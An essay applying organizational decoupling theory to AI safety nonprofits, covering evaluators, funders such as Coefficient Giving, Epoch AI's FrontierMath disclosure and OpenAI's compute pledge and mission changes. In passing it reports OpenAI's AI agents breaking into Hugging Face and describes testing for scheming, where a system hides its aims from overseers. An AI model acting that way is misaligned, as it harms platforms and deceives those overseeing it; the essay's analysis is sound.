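# Policy-practice and means-ends decoupling in research nonprofits, with AI safety groups as the test case

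## The two gaps and why AI safety groups raise the question

In the study of organizations, decoupling is a separation between two things that outsiders expect to go together, such as a factory's safety rules and how its workers handle the machines. Researchers distinguish two forms. Policy-practice decoupling is a gap between what an organization formally says it does and what it does. Means-ends decoupling is a gap between work an organization carries out as promised and the goal the work should advance. Scholars developed both ideas by studying schools, hospitals, companies and charities. The ideas also apply to a newer kind of nonprofit, the research group that tries to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Outsiders can count such a group's reports but cannot see whether the danger has shrunk.

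Suppose a nonprofit has ten staff and a $2 million grant. It is an evaluator, meaning it tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or behavior and reports the results. Its grant proposal promises six evaluations a year. Its stated mission is to reduce existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that AI causes human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

If the evaluator has published only two reports by December, that is policy-practice decoupling in its plainest form. The gap is less obvious if six reports appear but four of them record an afternoon's run of a public question set instead of the weeks of hands-on testing the proposal promised. In either case, a board member can find the gap by comparing the reports with the proposal.

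Now suppose the evaluator delivers six careful evaluations on time, but the companies that built the models file the reports away and release the models on the dates they had already chosen. Suppose also that the capability under test later proves to have no bearing on how an AI catastrophe could happen. The staff did everything they promised, but the goal is no closer. This is means-ends decoupling. Comparing the proposal with the reports would not reveal it, because the two match.

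In a third version of the year, a company reads one of the six reports and delays a release by a month. Nobody knows whether the delay made a catastrophe slightly less likely or made no difference. The step from delay to lower risk is an unverified link, meaning that evidence has neither confirmed nor refuted it, and it is too early to call it a gap. Real AI safety groups mostly resemble this version, which is why judging them is hard. The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. A funder can ask for four missing reports, but asking for more reports will not help if the six it has do no good.

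### Where the distinction comes from

In the 1970s, most theories of organization held that departments, job titles and written procedures exist because they coordinate work well. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave another reason. Laws, professions and public opinion prescribe what a proper organization should have, such as a personnel department, a safety program or perhaps a research unit. Meyer and Rowan called these prescriptions myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking their effect on results, not that they are false. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy, which brings money and better odds of survival, whether or not they improve the work.

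General prescriptions may not fit the particular work an organization does. A government curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room. A Nobel laureate on the faculty attracts grants and good students but provides less teaching per dollar of salary than an ordinary hire would. Enforcing every rule would hurt the work, and inspecting everything closely would produce a public record of inconsistency. Meyer and Rowan argued that managers therefore keep the formal structure separate from the daily work. They delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely, make inspection ceremonial and let staff resolve conflicts informally. A shared assumption that everyone is acting in good faith holds such an organization together. Meyer and Rowan denied that this was fraud and thought it might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts.

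Their argument applies directly to research nonprofits. They listed research and development units, along with schools and government bureaus, as organizations whose outputs are hard to appraise, unlike carmakers, whose customers can inspect the car. They also wrote that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," and that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Such a hospital keeps its promise to treat patients, but the treatment may not restore their health. The 1977 article therefore used one word, "decoupling," for both gaps. It was theoretical and offered propositions and illustrations but no measurements.

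Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished the two gaps. Reviewing the research since Meyer and Rowan, they argued that scholars had focused on the gap between policy and practice while the gap between means and ends became more common and more consequential. They attributed this to demands for accountability, because outside pressure for transparency pushes organizations to bring their practices into line with their policies. An inspector can check whether a charity held the job training it announced much more easily than whether the training reduced poverty. The pressure therefore closes the gap between policy and practice but leaves the connection between practices and goals obscure. Bromley and Powell expected this to lead to growing bureaucracy, constant reform and a drift of resources away from core goals.

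Figures from American charities support the argument up to a point. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked about strategic plans, which set out an organization's goals and how it will reach them. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, and 80 of those leaders discussed it in enough detail for analysis. In 24 cases the plan went unused, and some leaders could not find it. In 49 cases planning had become routine; the director of a youth group compared it to painting the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of the 80 had started planning to meet an immediate need, often a funder's demand. About twice as many charities made planning routine as left their plans unused, which is not what the older theory would predict.

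The interviews also show that an organization can break a promise it made sincerely. The leader of an infertility support group recalled that the group made many decisions in long planning sessions, then discovered it could not afford to hire anyone to carry them out. A funder who finds a policy-practice gap has to ask whether the organization lacked the will or the resources.

These numbers are limited because they rest on directors' own accounts from one region, and about half the charities had annual budgets below $200,000. When two of the researchers rechecked a subsample, they agreed on how a charity had used its plan 74% of the time. More important, a strategic plan is a management tool that is peripheral to a charity's work, while evaluations are all of an evaluator's work. Because management tools become routine without proven benefit, there is reason to examine the core work too,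 but this is not evidence of what an examination would find.

Later writers described the shift from one gap to the other as a sequence. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a review of two decades of studies, describes an organization that first adopts a policy for show, then starts to implement it in earnest as monitoring tightens, and may still miss the goal. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, treated the gap between policy and practice as the classic notion of decoupling and questioned extending the term to the gap between means and ends. Their worry concerns the theory, and a funder can set it aside, because a charity that keeps its promises to no effect has a problem whatever the gap is called.

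### Opacity

Means-ends decoupling is common in fields where observers have difficulty identifying what organizations do, establishing which policies cause which outcomes, and measuring the results. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, called this condition opacity. Wijen's case was sustainability labels, such as those certifying that coffee was grown under decent working conditions or that timber was logged carefully. A shopper cannot tell from a banana how the grower treated the pickers. Even an auditor who visits the plantation may not know whether the label's rules caused the good conditions there, and the state of a river downstream depends on many farms at once.

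The parts can come separately, and for the hypothetical evaluator they do:

- **Practices.** The reports are public, but some of the testing happens on unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. An outsider sees the write-up and has to trust the account of the method. This is a moderate difficulty, and better documentation would ease it.
- **Causes.** If a company delays a release after an evaluation, its own engineers may have wanted the delay anyway. The people who know are inside the company and may disagree with one another.
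- **Results.** The goal is a lower probability of an event that has never happened. No instrument reads that probability before or after the evaluator's work.

Documenting methods would do little to resolve the other two difficulties, and pressure for documentation can backfire. Wijen argued that strict, uniform rules in an opaque field make compliance easier to secure but the goal harder to achieve.

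Opacity also explains why studies of a field can disagree for years. Wijen found that some studies of sustainability standards reported benefits, some reported modest benefits, and others found no relation or a negative one. The general effect of the labels is therefore unsettled, which is different from showing that they fail, and individual labels may well differ.

### Six possible cases

One question is whether the organization carried out its policy, and another is whether its work, promised or not, advanced the goal. The answer to the first is yes or no, and the answer to the second is yes, no or unknown, which gives six combinations.

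| | Goal advanced | Goal not advanced | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy carried out** | A charity delivers malaria nets as promised, and fewer people die | Partners in a research consortium commit substantial resources, and the project misses its goal | A charity works by its strategic plan, and its director cannot tell whether the plan helps the mission |
| **Policy not carried out** | Staff bend formal rules that would have held up the work, and the work gets done | A firm takes a sustainability label and leaves its production as it was | A charity leaves its strategic plan in a drawer, and nobody can tell whether the mission suffers |

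The malaria case shows how much evidence a result needs to count as "goal advanced". Against Malaria Foundation's web page *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) displays a count of about 474 million nets funded and 853 million people protected. The second number is the first multiplied by 1.8, so it adds no observation of anyone's health. A claim about deaths also needs an estimate of how much a net lowers the risk of dying, which researchers can obtain by comparing people with and without nets. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) makes a claim about deaths, crediting the grantmaker's support for evidence-backed health programs with saving over 100,000 lives. The figure is the funder's own, and no one can identify the people saved, but researchers can test whether the treatments improve survival.

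The consortium example comes from earlier work by Jabbouri that Jabbouri and colleagues cite as a standard instance of means-ends decoupling. The example of staff who bend the rules comes from Meyer and Rowan, who described committed employees keeping work running through informal arrangements that the rules did not allow. Their case is a useful reminder to anyone auditing a nonprofit that a policy-practice gap can be justified. If the hypothetical evaluator had dropped two of its six evaluations to test a dangerous new model that nobody foresaw at the time of the proposal, it would have a policy-practice gap and might deserve praise for it.

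Both examples under "not known" are the strategic plans of the Bay Area charities. Bromley and colleagues classed all 49 charities that used their plans as cases of means-ends decoupling, because leaders "did not know for certain" whether planning served the mission. Wijen and Jabbouri reserve the phrase mainly for organizations that comply but fall short. The published term is confusing because it covers both means that failed and means that nobody has been able to assess. It is clearer to keep "means-ends decoupling" for work that evidence shows does not advance the goal, and to call work that nobody has been able to assess "unverified".

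Whether a program is known to fail or its effect is simply unknown changes what a funder should do. A funder who learns that a program does not work should stop paying for it or insist on a redesign. If the effect is unknown, the funder may pay for a test or, where no test is possible, decide whether the chance of success is worth the money. A lack of evidence for an effect counts against a program only if someone looked in a way that would probably have found one. A large trial in which children with nets died as often as children without them would be strong evidence that the nets fail, but the lack of a trial would not be evidence either way.

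Another reason to keep the columns separate is that counting "not known" as decoupling would classify every organization in an opaque field as decoupled from the day it opened, however carefully it evaluated its work. But a group may also make the opposite mistake and, for decades, treat the lack of proof that it fails as a record of success. An organization that could easily learn whether its work helps, but chooses not to, has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt than one whose question nobody can yet answer. Meyer and Rowan's hospitals had the weaker claim, because they avoided data on cures that they could have collected.

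### AI safety groups

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a loose network of researchers, organizations and donors who try to reduce extreme risks from AI with private money. The dangers that concern the network include biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and AI systems that escape human control. The worst would be existential, meaning they would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Critics consider some of the scenarios speculative. Whether or not the critics are right, Campos and Schiff point out, future harms cannot be studied now, so the groups get little feedback on whether their strategies work. A malaria charity would see from death figures that its strategy was bad, but an AI safety group could follow a bad strategy for twenty years without any comparable signal.

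The groups do several kinds of work, and many do more than one.

Technical research groups look for ways to make AI systems controllable, understandable or secure, and publish papers and tools. The history of one of the oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bears directly on means and ends. As Campos and Schiff recount, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. In 2005 the institute turned to countering the risks of such a system, after its staff realized that the technology could do humanity great harm. It changed direction because its staff no longer believed the work served people, not because an inspector had caught it breaking a promise.

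Evaluators test models, as the hypothetical nonprofit does. METR, a research organization, estimates the length of software tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Evaluation can also overlap with investigation. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to examine what had happened. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them was Redwood Research, a technical research nonprofit.

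Policy and advocacy groups press for regulation, independent audits of AI companies or controls on chip exports. They produce briefings, draft laws and campaigns. A vote in a legislature is visible, so these groups can sometimes point to a change in the world, though many other people will have worked for the same vote.

Training programs supply the field with people. The best known, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), began as a side project of students connected with Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's letter, it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, admits 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is good evidence against a policy-practice gap, since MATS promises to prepare people for such careers and most of its alumni have them. The figure doesn't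 show how many would have entered the field without the program, or whether their work makes AI safer.

Most of this activity depends on a handful of funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By its own account, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including $157 million to technical AI safety research through more than 200 grants, up from $46 million for such research a year earlier. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of funders, also counts policy, training and other AI safety work, and puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at about $400 million, over six times that of the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, though the digest's numbers are rough and partly overlap.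 According to Stan, Redwood Research alone runs on a $36 million Coefficient Giving grant. Coefficient Giving also helps to create groups it may later support, most recently through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety initiatives. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, depends on AI, the industry under scrutiny. In a group like the hypothetical evaluator, ten people's jobs may depend on one grantmaker's confidence, and the six reports are the part of the group's work that the grantmaker can most easily check.

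## Compare what the organization says with what it does

A gap between policy and practice is usually easier to find than one between means and ends, because both the promises and the work tend to be on paper. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator, with its ten staff and $2 million grant, promised its funder that seven of the ten would work on dangerous-capability tests. These measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A board member checking whether the evaluator kept its word should list its promises before looking at its work, because people who start with the work tend to remember the promises that match it.

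Some of an organization's promises are more binding than others. The evaluator's mission, to reduce existential risk from AI, is so broad that almost any year's work would fit it. A published research agenda is more specific, but readers expect researchers to revise it. The grant agreement is the most binding, because the funder paid on the basis of it.

| Promise | Where the evaluator made it | What to check it against |
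|---|---|---|
| Seven of ten staff on dangerous-capability tests | Grant agreement | Payroll, time records, conversations with staff |
| Six evaluations a year, each with weeks of hands-on testing | Grant proposal | Published reports and the test logs behind them |
| New methods for detecting deceptive models | Published agenda | Papers, code and unfinished drafts |
| No money from companies whose models it tests | Conflict-of-interest policy | Contracts, invoices and tax filings |

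Every record is incomplete. American charities file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, which is a good place to check where money went. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit at the top of the OpenAI group reported one employee and $7.8 million in spending, including $7.6 million in grants. The form doesn't show how the company the nonprofit controls divided its staff or computing power. It is also slow to appear, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it more than ten months after the end of the year it covers. Time records are more current and more detailed, but employees fill them in themselves and usually know what the grant requires.

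Suppose the evaluator promised seven full-time staff for dangerous-capability tests and its time records add up to six and a half. One resignation at midyear would account for that 7% shortfall, and no sensible funder would call it decoupling. If the records add up to two, the evaluator delivered 29% of the staff time it promised. At an average cost of $200,000 per person, about $1 million of the $1.4 million meant for these tests went to other work.

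Before accusing anyone, the board member should check who the number includes. Perhaps three engineers maintain the software that runs the tests, so the count is five with them and two without. The board member should follow the wording of the grant agreement and, if it is unclear, report both numbers. The board member should also check whether the evaluator kept its other promises. If two people still produced six careful evaluations, the evaluator broke its staffing promise but kept the one the funder probably cares about more.

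### When the plan changes

Researchers should change their plans when they learn something. Suppose the evaluator decides in March that the theft of AI models is a greater danger than their untested capabilities. It writes to its funder, updates its website and moves five people to security research. A December audit should then compare the evaluator's work with the new plan. If the audit finds two people on capability tests, the evaluator has done what it said it would do. The funder may think the new plan is worse, but that is a disagreement about strategy. The same applies to an older group that openly changes course, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has done.

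If the evaluator moves the same five people and tells nobody, its funder, donors and job applicants keep relying on a description that is no longer true. That may be decoupling, but some grant agreements leave staffing to the director's judgment, and news of an emergency change in late November may not have reached the funder by December. The case for decoupling is much stronger if the evaluator used the old description to raise more money after the move. An announcement also has to reach the people who relied on the promise, and quietly editing a web page may not do that.

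### Deliberate and unplanned gaps

A funder who finds a gap still has to learn how it arose. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies in seven industries that had all adopted policies on social and environmental responsibility. They matched the companies in twos and threes by industry and size, with at least one in each group that carried out its policies and one that did so poorly or unevenly. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and union officials. They checked the interviews against company documents and rating agencies' scores.

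The 17 companies made similar commitments, but only seven carried out their policies consistently. All 17 had an ethical code and mentioned benefits to society in their mission statements. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members pledge responsible conduct, and the one that had not joined was among the seven. Of the other ten, five carried out their policies in part and five did not carry them out.

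In three companies the gap was deliberate. Outsiders could not easily see what went on inside, and executives thought of social responsibility mainly as protection against risk, so putting the policy into practice looked like an unnecessary cost. The staff in charge of it worked in communications or corporate relations. In another three, nobody had planned the gap. Outsiders wanted conflicting things, managers disagreed about what the policy required, and local units acted independently. People outside one technology company often knew more about practice in its overseas operations than its headquarters did. These unplanned gaps arose even where outsiders could see what the company was doing.

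Secrecy alone did not produce a gap between policy and practice. A food company and an energy company, both in industries that outsiders find hard to inspect, carried out their policies because their managers saw business opportunities in being trusted. A bank with similar motives had a mediocre record, but it had adopted its policy only in 2004, later than the others, and its ratings subsequently improved. Apparent decoupling in a new organization may therefore be a delay in putting its policy into practice.

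Crilly and colleagues compared outsiders' ratings of companies with an agency's ratings and found that the outsiders were too generous in banking and food. The outsiders had given weight to codes whose signatories monitor themselves. An evaluator's membership in a voluntary code is likewise a promise, so a funder should count it as part of what the evaluator says it does.

These results are more useful for knowing what to look for than for estimating how often it occurs. The researchers chose companies to include both good and bad performers, and the two patterns accounted for only a little over half of the decoupling in the sample. Still, an AI safety evaluator faces some of the same conditions. Outsiders cannot watch tests on unreleased models, so a deliberate gap would be easy to hide. The evaluator's funders may want warnings about catastrophe, while the companies that give it access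 may want practical help with a release. Staff who disagree about which comes first could drift from the plan without anyone deciding to break it. Managers disagreed with one another in both kinds of company, so a funder cannot tell from disagreement alone which kind of gap it has found. Asking who is responsible for keeping the promise helps more. If that is the person who writes to donors, and the research staff have never heard of the promise, it was probably made for show.

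The interviews with Bay Area charities suggest that before funding an organization, a funder should ask who took part in its strategic planning. Of the 49 charities that made strategic planning routine, 90% had involved people beyond the director and the board, such as staff or clients, compared with 67% of the 24 that left their plans unused. Half of those 24 had a director who had been in the job for two years or less, compared with 31% of the 49. About nine in ten plans in both groups answered a pressing need, so that motive did not predict whether a charity would use its plan. One youth center's director said of planning, "I think it's helpful because it's what other people want."

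The groups are small, and Bromley and colleagues stress that they found associations, not causes. But a funder can easily ask whether the people who will run the tests helped write the proposal. If the director came up with "seven of ten staff" alone on the night of the deadline, the number is worth checking by midyear.

### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that publishes data and research on the progress of AI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished math problems. According to Fortune (2025), leading models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On December 20 OpenAI announced its new model o3 had solved about 25%, and on the same day Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

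The first four versions of Epoch AI's FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI, and the fifth disclosed its funding in a line of thanks. In January 2025 a contractor objected in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To prevent leaks, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not to discuss the problems by email. Many of them did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work, and the contractor had heard secondhand that OpenAI could see the answers.

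Epoch AI accepted most of the criticism. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, replied under the post, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." Besiroglu said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who the funder was and what data the funder could see, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally.

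*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI's later account, makes the contract sound less restrictive. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI in public, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 launch. But nothing in the agreement stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore explains why the public did not hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of the mathematicians heard nothing about the sponsor. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but a reserve of 50. Besiroglu had presented that reserve as an existing safeguard, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician described it as still in development.

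Whether this was policy-practice decoupling depends on what Epoch AI had promised. It delivered the hard benchmark it had promised. The promise it broke was mostly implicit. Contributors took great care to keep the problems secret, so they could reasonably assume that AI developers would not see them. Epoch AI had no written disclosure policy to violate, but this was still a serious lapse for an organization whose mission is to improve the shared understanding of AI.

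Some of the anger came from people who expected Epoch AI to reduce the risks of AI and thought the benchmark would help OpenAI build stronger models. Their worry is fair, but Epoch AI does not promise to reduce those risks. On its *Funders* page, current to October 2026, Epoch AI describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good and acknowledges that its projects may speed it up. Objecting to this mission does not show that Epoch AI fails to carry it out.

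After the complaint, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. This promise is easier to check because it is explicit. Epoch AI now lists three projects for OpenAI, two of them in 2026, along with work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with the promise. But it gives dollar amounts only for donations, such as $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and not for its contracts with companies, so readers can't tell how much it depends on OpenAI. It also doesn't state on that page which company can see which data.

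### OpenAI's pledge and its changing mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and later created a company under the nonprofit's control. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this effort. Without compute, or processing power, an alignment team can do little with large models. Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

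According to one of these people, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20% in the pledge. It could have meant a fifth of the July 2023 computing power in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with the bulk in the fourth. If the team never came close to 20% in its first ten months, that would break the pledge only on the first reading. Dissolving the team with more than three years left is harder to reconcile with any reading, unless the computing power went to similar work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI has since described the pledge as covering safety work across the whole company, though the original announcement tied it to the new team's effort.

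The evidence is good but incomplete. Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Leike wrote publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute," which supports the account of a shortage but not a particular percentage. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in general terms, writing that they favored rigorous testing of models under development and that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. A policy-practice gap is likely, but only OpenAI's internal allocation records could show its size. A funder can avoid this kind of dispute by writing a rate and a reporting date into the agreement, such as 5% of chip-hours each quarter, with figures due a month later.

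A contract can undercut a promise before it comes due. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to assist it instead. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes a magazine account in which Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, discovered that a pending deal with Microsoft would let Microsoft block mergers. According to the account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and then had another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman does not remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, Anthropic, so the text of the contract is better evidence than either man's memory.

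OpenAI has also changed what it promises. Charities briefly describe their mission on their tax returns, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they deserve their exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. At first OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, to share its plans openly and to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It dropped the sentence about sharing in 2018, and in 2021 it began to describe itself as the builder of the technology. In 2022 it added the word "safely." For 2024 it cut the text to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and left out both safety and freedom from financial pressure.

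Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed that "safely" was missing from OpenAI's mission statement and wrote about it for the Fletcher School at Tufts University. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, quotes Ebrahim's concern that boards are hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it. Gioino also quotes OpenAI's explanation that "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal." The article wrongly states that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing. It appeared only in those for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier ones mentioned "safe" AI. OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity" in the 2024 return's list of the year's accomplishments.

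An organization can close the gap between what it says and what it does either by doing more or by promising less. An auditor who compares this year's conduct only with this year's mission statement would miss a weakened promise, which is a reason to keep the old versions. Rewriting a mission is not itself decoupling, though, and OpenAI explained its new wording when it announced its restructuring.

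OpenAI made more specific promises when it completed its restructuring in October 2025. It turned its company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and accepted 20 conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, compared the conditions with the public record in September 2026 and found mixed results. The nonprofit's safety committee has the power to hold up model releases, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested delays twice and met no resistance. OpenAI also had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. After ten months it had not done so, though the deadline had not yet passed. The coalition found no public evidence that the safety committee had its own staff, so it is unclear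 whether it did.

The result is clearer for OpenAI's safety framework, in which the company promised to update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI designated a model called Astra as critical in cyber operations without having made the update. OpenAI had announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards, revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. That is a real response, but it does not fulfill the promise to update the framework first.

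### Are evaluators independent?

Some critics within the AI safety community make a broader charge against evaluators, naming METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which is a government body. All three evaluators stress the value of independent or external testing, but AI companies decide whether an evaluator may test an unreleased model, when it may start and what it must keep confidential. People also move between evaluators and the companies. The critics conclude that evaluators cannot risk speaking out against companies that could deny them access.

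Defenders reply that few people have the necessary expertise and that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. They would rather critics focus on particular decisions than on who used to work with whom. METR's chief executive has openly discussed the group's dependence on companies in an interview, so it is hard to accuse METR of hiding it.

Much of this dispute is about what "independent" means. It may mean that the company does not pay for the test, that it cannot change the findings, or that it cannot punish the evaluator for publishing them. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy rules out payment and company edits, and its contracts confirm both, but the company can end access on a day's notice. The evaluator has followed its policy but still depends on the company for access. If a contract instead lets the company remove findings, the evaluator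 has broken its policy, even if the company never uses the clause. A funder should therefore ask to see the access agreements. It should also ask for an example of the evaluator publishing something a company disliked, and whether the evaluator then got access to the company's next model.

The critics also complain that evaluators rarely mention extinction in public, although fear of it motivates many of their employees and funders. An evaluator that promised to measure what models can do has not broken that promise by leaving extinction out, and plain measurements may persuade readers who distrust predictions of catastrophe. But a board member should compare the grant proposal with the website. If the evaluator tells its funder that every test is meant to prevent extinction, and tells the public only that it is improving the science of measurement, it is giving two audiences different accounts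 of its purpose. Its practice may match both accounts, but people reading its reports would want to know what it told the funder. Their further objection that evaluations cannot reduce risk without laws to back them up is about means-ends decoupling.

### How common is the gap?

We can't calculate from these cases how many AI safety nonprofits fail to do what they say. The cases came to light because a contractor complained, employees resigned or a coalition was watching, and groups that keep their promises rarely make the news. OpenAI is also a poor comparison for a nonprofit with ten staff, since it has investors and sells products. Epoch AI is a closer one, but its failure was not disclosing a sponsor, and it did produce the work it had promised. The cases do establish that an organization with a public-spirited mission can still say one thing and do another, and that confidentiality agreements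 with AI companies can hide this from the people who would object.

A large funder could measure how often grantees' work differs seriously from what they proposed. Suppose reviewers drew 30 of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for technical AI safety research at random, compared each proposal with the record and found no serious gap. If 10% of all the grants had such a gap, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 4% (0.9 to the 30th power), so the true share would probably be below 10%. If six of the 30 had one, the estimated share would be around 20%, with a plausible range of about 8% to 39%. The reviewers would need access to contracts and time records, but they would not need to agree on how an AI catastrophe might happen.

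## Write out the steps from funded work to lower risk

An evaluator can keep every promise in its grant agreement and still leave the risk from AI unchanged. To judge whether that has happened, a funder has to know how the evaluator expects its reports to make a catastrophe less likely. Nonprofits call this explanation a theory of change. Many are hard to dispute because they are vague. For example, "Our evaluations inform better decisions about AI" could be true of almost any report that someone has read.

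A more useful version breaks the mission into claims that could each turn out to be false. For the hypothetical evaluator, with its six reports a year, the claims and the evidence against them might look like this:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The work is good enough to find a dangerous capability | Another tester, or a criminal, later finds one that the report missed |
| Someone with the power to act learns of the finding | The people who set the release date receive the report after the release |
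| That person acts | The company releases the model on the planned date with the planned safeguards |
| The action lowers the risk | The company waits a month, then releases the same model with the same safeguards |
| None of this would have happened anyway | The company's own testers had already found the problem |

Delivering six careful reports on time supports only part of the first claim. The last claim is about the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. This claim is easy to forget because the other four can be true even if the evaluator made no difference.

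It helps to write the steps in reverse order. The evaluator can start with an action that would lower risk, such as delaying a release until a safeguard works, and then ask who can order the delay, what that person would need to know, and by when. An evaluator that does this in January may discover, while the problem is still easy to fix, that the company settles its release dates two weeks before the reports are due.

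Other groups depend on different claims. A training program lowers risk only if it teaches well, its graduates find work in the field, they would not have entered the field without the program, and their work lowers risk.

### Adoption and effectiveness

*Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) uses a shorter formula, in which impact equals adoption times effectiveness. Adoption means that people use the work, and effectiveness means that using it brings the goal closer. The formula multiplies the two because the work has no impact if either is zero.

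An ordinary company can survive on adoption alone, because customers pay to use its product. A nonprofit needs both adoption and impact, but the feedback it gets is mostly about adoption. One reader replied that impact is not strictly harder to achieve than profit, because far more people compete to get rich. Brinkman and colleagues' point about feedback still holds, since a nonprofit that fails may get its grant renewed, whereas a company that fails runs out of money.

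They list three reasons projects fail, and treat them as points on a spectrum:

- **Wrong problem.** The project addresses something with little influence on existential risk. Their example is research on the fairness of AI systems, if the main danger is systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.
- **Wrong solution.** The problem is real, but even competent work on it does not help. A study of a model's inner workings can be technically new and still be of no use for making the model safe.
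- **Poor execution.** The plan could work, but the people carrying it out do it badly.

The first two lead to means-ends decoupling. Poor execution can lead to either means-ends or policy-practice decoupling. An evaluator that rushes its tests may break a promise about how long it would spend on them. If its staff spend the promised weeks but a software bug makes the model fail tasks it can do, the evaluator misses the danger even though it kept its promise.

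Brinkman and colleagues think low adoption is fairly easy to spot, and a group can respond by trying something else. Low effectiveness is harder to see. A project may have users, citations and funding and still achieve nothing, or even do harm, without its staff realizing it. They call this "hidden failure." They explain why such failures would be hard to notice but don't count them, so a funder has a reason to ask about effectiveness without assuming the answer.

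### Apollo Research's theory of change

Apollo Research has written out its assumptions more fully than most evaluators. It tests AI systems for scheming, in which a system hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. Apollo began under a nonprofit sponsor and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) uses "auditing" broadly, to cover tests of models as well as reviews of a developer's training plans, security and management.

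In the most direct route Apollo describes, an evaluation identifies a dangerous system, and the developer then does not release it or denies it tools such as internet access. Apollo also describes slower routes. Reliable tests would let researchers see whether a safety technique had worked, so they could try again before a mistake became a disaster. A striking demonstration might persuade lawmakers to act. Developers who expect an audit might be more careful from the start.

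Apollo then lists eight assumptions and concedes that if they are wrong, auditing may be a poor use of talent and time, or the strategy may have to change a great deal.

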